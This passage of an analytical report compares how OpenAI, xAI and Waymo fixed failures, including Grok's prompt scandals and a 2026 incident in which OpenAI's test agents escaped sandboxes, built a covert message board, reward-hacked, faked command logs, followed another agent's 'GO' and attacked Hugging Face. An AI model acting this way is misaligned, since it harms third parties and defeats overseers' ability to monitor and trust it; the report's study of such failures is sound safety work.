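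Evidence from 2026 is patchier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental health tests with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which no single message reveals an intention to self-harm, so the model has to recognize it from the whole exchange. Failing to do so is close to the weakness the Stanford team found. But OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, because its tests and grading change. Outsiders therefore can't track sycophancy or emotional reliance from one model to the next.

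OpenAI appears to have kept at least part of its promise to communicate. *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, which might once have received only a short release note. The promise to block launches is much harder to verify, because the public wouldn't know about a blocked launch unless OpenAI reported it.

The retraining looks like good single-loop learning, but the evidence for double-loop learning, which would mean that OpenAI also changed its values, is mixed. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI had released it anyway, which suggests that it would accept some loss of popularity for safety. In October, however, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI calls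 its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That may be right, but daily return was also the measure on which HH had done so well.

### Four failures of Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. It replies publicly when users tag it in posts on Musk's social network X. Its best-known failures had four different triggers.

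| Failure | Cause given by the company | Fix announced |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump | One employee changed the prompt without approval | Remove the instruction |
| May 2025: unprompted replies about "white genocide" | Someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt | Publish prompts; require review; monitor around the clock |
| July 2025: antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | An update brought back obsolete instructions | Remove the old code; rebuild the system; publish the new prompt |
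| January 2026: sexualized images of real people | "Bad actors" misused the image tool | Limit the tool to paying users on X; block edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt and had spotted the problem.

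Open prompts had helped users detect the change, but Babuschkin's explanation of the cause blames only a person's mistake. Before the incident, one employee could already change a public chatbot's instructions alone, and removing the line did not fix that.

Less than three months later, Grok began answering questions about baseball salaries and Medicaid with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 one morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Its code review process "was circumvented", according to the statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The failure had clearly recurred, because one person had again put an unapproved instruction into the live system. The Decoder, a technology news site, also noted that the two explanations were similar.

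This time the promised fixes addressed the cause. A system that refuses any edit without a second person's approval would rank near the top of the action hierarchy. But xAI did not explain how the May edit had bypassed its existing review, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the new check could be bypassed in the same way. xAI also did not name the person responsible.

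The July failure began late on July 7, when xAI updated code that fed instructions to Grok. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, mocked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation, the most detailed of the four, which says the update accidentally included obsolete instructions. Engineers removed lines and ran experiments, and found three that had caused the trouble. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

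xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user, and to repeat whatever extreme views were already in a thread. Musk put it more briefly and called Grok "too eager to please". Although the posts looked nothing like ChatGPT's flattery, the diagnosis was similar. In both cases a company had pushed a chatbot toward pleasing people without testing well enough what it would do to please them.

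More faults appeared within days of the release of a new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the recent scandal and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's first. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompt. The edits included an instruction to rely on Grok's own analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Both fixes belong near the bottom of the action hierarchy.

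The fourth failure involved Grok's tools for generating and editing images, which became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. By January, people were using them to make sexualized fakes of real women, and researchers warned that some images appeared to show children. The first restriction stopped non-paying users from making or editing images with Grok on X. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in clothing such as bikinis. The German broadcaster DW reported that this rule covered all users, including subscribers.

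The block applied to Grok's account on X, but Grok also had its own app. Journalists used the app to make such images with a free account that same evening, according to a report carried by TechYes (2026), and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that people could easily bypass the restriction. The fix was too narrow to stop even the original failure, since the company still offered the same ability in the app.

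The dispute has since moved to the courts. In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" and that X's January statements about its fix were misleading (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when people found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against those users' accounts and notifies the police.

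### Could open prompts and review have prevented the next failure?

A strict review rule in February would probably have prevented the May incident, if the software had enforced it. xAI said the May change violated its policies, so a reviewer should have rejected it.

The July case is less clear. xAI described the update as a mistake in the code and did not suggest that anyone had bypassed review. A reviewer who read only the new code might not have seen the old instructions it would restore. To catch them, the reviewer would have needed the complete text Grok was about to receive and tests of how Grok would respond to hostile posts. The invented medical assistant example had the same gap, because the company needed both a barrier and the right questions.

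Publishing the prompts didn't help in July either, because the published version was incomplete. Willison (2025) found that the line about offending people who are politically correct never appeared in the history of xAI's public prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt there automatically.

Even a complete record would mainly have shortened the failure, because readers can object to a prompt only after they see it, and by then Grok may already be using it. The company must also agree with them. A few days before the July posts, xAI had publicly added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that The Verge reported this change on July 7, the day before the worst posts. xAI did not blame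 that instruction in its explanation, but removed it from Grok 3 afterwards. According to The Decoder, the prompt for Grok 4 still contained a similar permission.

The image scandal is the hardest failure to blame on poor control over changes. Virginia's lawsuit quotes published prompts that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. If the quotations are fair, anybody could have read these instructions. Publishing them gave the state evidence to use later, but it did not make xAI choose different ones. Review might not have done so either, because reviewers only stop changes they dislike, and xAI had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions.

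xAI's defense deserves some weight. An employee's edit, an unauthorized edit, a coding error and an image tool are different triggers, and the company removed each of the first three soon after it became public. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the South Africa replies or the obsolete July instructions came back. Its explanations also improved, from one blamed employee in February to exact times and tested causes in July. A company that changes its product as fast as xAI did will have varied accidents, and two or three of them need not share a cause.

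Some critics of Grok point to its instructions, while others blame the underlying model. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor, told Czopek that chatbots of this kind reflect their creators, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so the failure showed that xAI took a looser approach to safety. Before the July explanation appeared, the computer scientist Talia Ringer said that xAI probably needed to retrain the model and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a story carried by Value The Markets.

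No single version of the critics' view fits all four cases equally well. Poor control over changes explains February, May and part of July, but not the images. Instructions that favored provocation explain July and probably the images, but not February, when the instruction protected two powerful men from criticism. Bicking's explanation applies most widely, because a model with firm safeguards of its own should resist both malicious users and bad prompts, whoever wrote them. It remains a plausible guess until it is tested, but it is also the easiest to test, since anyone could give the three lines from July to several companies' models and compare the results.

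xAI's February fix did not remove the cause of the May failure. Despite its promises in May, xAI neither published nor adequately tested the instructions that Grok received in July. Round-the-clock monitoring may have helped xAI react, but Grok still ran with the July update for 16 hours.

### The two companies on the five tests

| Test | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Good: covers the reward signals, the missing test and the decision to overrule testers | Weak in February and May, better in July; little on why the safeguards failed |
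| Action | Strong: a new training signal and new tests, after a quick patch | Mixed: promised review could be strong, but many fixes were prompt edits |
| Scope | Flattery first, then emotional reliance and delusions five months later | Usually the latest failure; the January block missed the app |
| Follow-through | Partly visible in published scores; no way to check blocked launches | Prompts published, but with important lines missing in July |
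| Recurrence | Probable: another model released without tests for a known risk | Clear between February and May; likely but harder to prove after that |

OpenAI did better than xAI, mainly because it changed how it trained its models and measured the result. But most of the evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from OpenAI itself. Outsiders know about the Slack channel and the usage target only because of interviews by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

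The number of scandals is a poor basis for comparing ChatGPT and Grok. Grok's worst replies were public posts, so thousands of people could see them within hours and journalists could quote them. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so a harmful pattern could continue for months before a family found the messages and contacted a lawyer. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, that was about 560,000 people, although most of them may have had those symptoms regardless of what ChatGPT told them.

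## What did OpenAI change after its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. No person told these agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack, so we can compare what the company did each time.

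### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers. Many of these agents were meant to have no internet access or contact with each other. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal download service that could reach the internet.

OpenAI's August 26 technical report traces the problem to the spring. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it could not get and left a note on the download service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe anyone acting on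 these findings.

The second warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They found that the agents were using the download service as a message board and as a way into other systems, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

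On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, staff opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Staff took it offline, removed the login that all the agents shared, blocked the route they had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to the service's developer. A rebuilt service went online early on July 6, and security testing resumed on July 7.

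The agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board 16 hours later. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some of its private code.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems set off another alarm, and this time staff investigated the wider activity. They connected it to the break-in on July 20 because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's download service, so it might eventually have traced the attack itself.

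### Why the first response was a patch

The July 5 response stopped the failure that staff had observed. After the rebuild, the agents' first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses failed. The agents then got out through a different weakness in the same service.

Most of the conditions behind the failure were still there. Isolated agents could still use a shared service that had its own route to the internet. ExploitGym still contained tasks that may have had no solution, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning while they worked on them. Rebuilding the server had deleted the messages, but OpenAI had trained the agents that rebuilt the message board during the weeks when the first one existed, and it later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

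According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. They therefore could not fix this cause, although on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier. Argyris and Schön would say this fell just short of learning, because only a few employees had the insight and the organization did not act on it.

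The response was otherwise competent. Staff preserved evidence, fixed the known vulnerability and warned the developer within two days. But if they had asked Lunney and colleagues' question, whether they could have detected the problem sooner, it would have led them back to the June 27 alert and from there to the message board.

### The causes OpenAI gave

OpenAI gives four main causes. The first is that training had rewarded cheating. Reinforcement learning can teach a model unintended shortcuts that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack.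 That model was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The second cause is impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared with a task that some model had solved, an unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

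OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

More than 198 of the tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires, which would be at least 269 tasks. If they are right, OpenAI's models had passed at least about 70 tasks that had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the final answer, so before July it may have counted some cheating as skill.

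The third cause is missing monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of misbehavior. It covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. The invented medical assistant company had a similar gap in its testing.

The fourth is weak escalation, meaning that people who saw something worrying did not get word to those who could act. In its summary, OpenAI admits some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

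All four causes existed before the attack, and together they explain why it was possible and why OpenAI noticed it so late. Few of the companies' postmortems discussed so far go as deep. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' behavior and charted how their misconduct grew during training, but it covers its staff's decisions in only a few sentences and says it is still reviewing them.

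### What outside investigators found

OpenAI also invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that study AI risk. Three of the researchers spent six days at its offices and analyzed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

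The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's technical report about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents had been trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to produce the right answer to any task. They still needed a way to make those answers look legitimate, because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. In its own summary, OpenAI agrees with the investigators on most of this.

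The right fix depends on the agents' motive. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Training agents to report a broken task and stop might have worked, because it would have given them a better option than fooling the scorer.

The two reports' accounts of tampering are also hard to reconcile. Some agents developed a way to make their record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the records they received, always as a small test. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. This matters because much of OpenAI's new safety plan depends on monitoring what agents do.

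Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Instances of that model made up about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if it had misled them. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say the report notes any cuts that were important to their conclusions. They also say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording.

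The investigation's most serious limit is the scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards and the planned fixes. The investigation therefore gives outside evidence about what the agents did, but none about why staff let the test continue in June or whether the fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to have much broader access after serious incidents.

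### How strong are the fixes?

OpenAI announced dozens of changes. The table ranks the main ones by how much they depend on a person or a model doing the right thing.

| Corrective action | Strength | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some training | Stopgap | Training resumes |
| Remove the download service; cut high-risk tests off from the internet | Stronger | Another unknown route out |
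| Require monitoring of agents' reasoning | Stronger if software blocks unmonitored runs; otherwise intermediate | Reasoning that monitors cannot read or trust |
| Pause after a severe alert unless staff can dismiss it within 30 minutes | Intermediate | Staff misjudge the alert or ignore the rule |
| Clarify who must escalate a concern and who can stop a run | Weaker | People forget or hesitate |
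| Train models to stop when a task is broken | Potentially stronger, but unproven | The lesson does not carry over to new situations |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The pause gave staff time to work on security, though it could not prevent failures after it ended, and OpenAI says it came at a significant cost. OpenAI changed its priorities by accepting delay for the sake of safety, and this is the best evidence of double-loop learning in its response. However, OpenAI says it was also responding to the abilities of Astra, its next model. The thezvi newsletter drew the same conclusion from an August statement in which the company began to require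 stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. Some of these changes might have come without the attack.

Cutting off the internet works much like the hospital tube that fits only one connector. OpenAI is also adding separate layers of protection, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out. This approach fits the cause well, but researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about, and future agents may find others.

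The monitoring requirement sensibly covers all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, whether or not the task involves security. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI used the incident to improve how well the monitors spot this behavior and then tried them on the same incident. In any case, staff had received a real alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

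The 30-minute rule deals with that problem more directly. In June, the test went on because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The June alert was real, so staff would have been expected to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI was still building automatic shutdowns in August, and until they exist a person has to decide to pause. CyberScoop therefore overstated the change when it reported that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically.

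OpenAI's timeline suggests the rule would have prevented some of the damage, but perhaps not all of it. On July 19, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A pause within 30 minutes would probably have prevented both. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted the credentials it exposed on their message board by 05:04. That took 29 minutes, so the rule would have been too slow unless an earlier alert had already triggered a pause.

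The new training environments address the models' behavior itself. OpenAI plans to reward agents that recognize a broken task and stop or ask for help, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Training agents not to do this would be a strong fix if it generalized, but OpenAI gave no results for it in its August report.

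According to the report, a different safeguard, the system prompt and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This shows that ordinary customers faced much less risk than the July tests suggest. It does not show that OpenAI had made the models themselves safer, because the comparison was between two ways of running a model, not between the model before and after new training.

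### What the August report left out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's report was also less technical than Hugging Face's and left out the real messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had already shown at a security conference. OpenAI's summary did quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning.

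Both leave out what OpenAI's team in May thought it was seeing, whom it told, and why the on-call staff in June considered it safe to continue. The staff may have had a reasonable explanation, since agents taking ExploitGym are supposed to attack software and a network scan might have looked like part of the test. If that was the reason, a useful fix would be to define which attacks are part of a test and treat any others as an emergency. Without knowing the reason, outsiders can't tell whether clearer escalation rules address the cause. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) likewise focused on missed warnings and gaps in governance.

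For almost two months, agents had been communicating in ways OpenAI had not approved, and at least two groups of employees had noticed. This seems to be an example of what Argyris and Schön call second-order error, the failure to question a bad process. OpenAI explains the process it will use next time, but not what kept people from objecting.

A different objection is that OpenAI treats the incident as an unlucky combination of familiar engineering problems. In its report, OpenAI calls the case an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. But it also says in the report that it cannot ensure every training task is solvable. It wants its models to be persistent and trains them to work together on some tasks. If these conditions are normal, we should expect them to coincide again.

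OpenAI's approach is practical because familiar problems lead to specific fixes. A company that describes its failure as a mystery may find it harder to say what it will do next. The risk is that OpenAI keeps blocking individual ways to cheat while its models keep finding new ones. Its plan tries to avoid this by also rewarding models for how they complete a task, and OpenAI says it wants techniques that work against kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen yet.

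Dramatic accounts of the agents can also distract from OpenAI's role. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the message board activity as the creation of several AI "civilizations", and critics objected that this took attention away from the company's lax security and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that criticism but says the comparison helped the public understand what had happened.

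In late September, The New York Times reported that the lack of monitoring may have been a choice. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the model releases on time, according to the Times passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI's August summary describes the gap in monitoring but doesn't mention these warnings. If the Times account is right, the cause was more than a missing escalation rule, because the employees did escalate their concern and the executives rejected it.

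### What later evidence shows about follow-through

OpenAI kept investigating after its August report. It had first called the attack a "security incident" (OpenAI, 2026), but it now treats the attack as one result of a broader problem with its models' behavior on its page of running updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. By late September it had notified dozens of outside organizations possibly affected by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The models' activity included getting around access controls, using exposed passwords and posting unwanted material on other people's websites.

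OpenAI usefully looked for related failures beyond the one that made the news. The results make it harder to defend calling the Hugging Face attack an "outlier". It was the most severe attack that OpenAI has found, but the underlying behavior also occurred at other times.

These discoveries do not show that the fixes failed. In at least some of the cases, agents had sent training and test data to outside services before OpenAI put its new safeguards in place. OpenAI can report an event long after it happens, so a growing list of cases may reflect a better search. OpenAI also delayed disclosing a related episode, according to Collins (2026) in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

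Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and warned that such firings were discouraging others from speaking up.

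Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who worked on an investigation. But OpenAI's new escalation process relies on employees reporting what they see. If they believe raising concerns could get them fired, better rules will not help much, whatever the real reasons for these dismissals were. The letter also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models closely. The monitoring requirement can't work without that ability, because software can detect misbehavior in a model's reasoning only if the reasoning is readable.

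In August, shortly before the technical report came out, 15 state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI to ask for more details about the incident, CyberScoop reported.

Outsiders can't easily measure whether the new training has made OpenAI's models less likely to cheat. They would ideally compare newer models with the research model that led the July attack, but OpenAI has locked it away. Even if a newer model rarely cheated in an outside test, the changes that followed the attack might not be the reason.

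A low rate of cheating can also be too high when a company runs many agents at once. If each run had an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 10,000 runs, we would expect around 100 cases. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and a single agent started the main message board that hundreds of others used to plan the attack. We could not learn from an average rate how often one agent's cheating would spread to others, or whether OpenAI's staff would now stop a test like the one they let continue in June.

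## What do Waymo's recalls show when regulators can check a fix?

Outsiders depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about its fixes. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has less control over the evidence. It has to describe its fixes in public filings, and school buses, police officers and other drivers record what its cars do afterwards. In two cases since 2025, Waymo reported updating every affected car, but the same kind of failure then happened again.

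### What a software recall is

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and provide a remedy. NHTSA publishes the report, which gives the number of vehicles involved, the defect, the remedy and a chronology of how the company found the defect. Owners of ordinary cars may have to take them to a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can install new software itself and finish a recall before filing the report.

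The word "recall" misleads people. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that one recall had "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road", but Waymo had updated all those cars three weeks before it filed the recall report.

NHTSA also checks whether a filing contains a real remedy. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a fix. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not described a remedy and had to amend the report. No regulator requires AI companies to amend a postmortem that lists only a temporary fix.

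### Stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, and they must stay stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too soon. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

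That December, Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and moved the car out of the way. The report identifies both the change that triggered the failure and the older feature that made it possible, but it doesn't explain why Waymo's testing missed the problem before the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

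Waymo's engineers found the behavior in October while investigating a rise in the number of school buses its cars had passed. On October 30 a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on every affected car between November 5 and November 17, which is better follow-through than hospitals usually manage.

Austin's school district kept its own record, which listed 19 violations by late November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, reported that five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

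The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children travel to and from school. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on December 5. It refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A suspension would have been a strong stopgap because it would have kept Waymo's cars off the road when school buses were carrying children.

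The five November violations don't prove that the update failed, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on December 1. By then, every affected car had been running the new software for two weeks, so a missing update can't explain it.

Waymo's recall report, filed nine days after the December violation, doesn't mention it. The report lists 12 citations "identified as related to this behavior", the last on November 14. Waymo may have concluded that the December car passed the bus for some other reason. If so, the report could be accurate and the problem still unsolved, because the recall dealt with only one of the reasons cars passed school buses. The process measure, the share of cars updated, had reached 100%, but parents and the school district cared about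 the outcome measure, how often cars passed a stopped bus.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violations continued in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one that shows how a software fix can miss a cause. The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board) is the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

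Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. After a fourth vehicle passed, a worker in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

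Waymo's November update was meant to stop the software from treating a waiting car as an obstacle. On January 12, the Waymo car waited until a person wrongly told it that it had no reason to wait. The update could therefore have worked as intended and still not have prevented this incident.

Worker error alone doesn't explain the incident, and the NTSB has not said what the worker could see. Reminding staff to be careful would be a weak fix, and giving them a clearer or longer view of the bus would be better. A stronger fix would be for the software to keep the car stopped whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the worker's answer. But the software referred the decision to a worker because it could not make it alone, and a strict rule might leave cars stuck behind parked buses.

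NHTSA had recognized that remote workers might be part of the problem. On December 3, almost six weeks earlier, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain what role these workers played around school buses, when they could let a car proceed, and how the company had changed the screens they used. Waymo's recall report a week later did not mention remote assistance.

Waymo's violations looked identical but seem to have had different causes, the opposite of the airline example, where one cause led to two accidents that looked unrelated. A broader description could still connect the violations, because in each case a single wrong judgment, by software or by a person, was enough to send a car past a bus that was loading children. If Waymo had asked in November how a car could ever leave a stopped school bus too early, it might have found both causes.

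### Did the school-bus fix fail?

In November 2026 NHTSA announced that most of the school-bus incidents it had counted came after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. This doesn't prove that the fix did nothing, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before that date, while NHTSA may have counted incidents for many months afterwards.

Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 stopped buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had dropped from 10 to 3. The fleet also grew during 2026, which would make the improvement per mile larger. But schools close in the summer, so the later period had fewer buses to pass.

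The best measure would be violations per stopped school bus encountered. NHTSA may be able to calculate this because it asked Waymo in December 2025 how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, but the public can't. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based partly on the regulator's filing, found that NHTSA had marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

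Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. If so, it may have found the other causes several months after calling its fixes sufficient, but it has not publicly explained what it changed after January. Citations may also miss many failures. NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, which documented 19 violations, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

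The November fix was incomplete. It may well have removed the cause that the company described, but Waymo's cars were still passing school buses two months later.

### Closed freeway lanes

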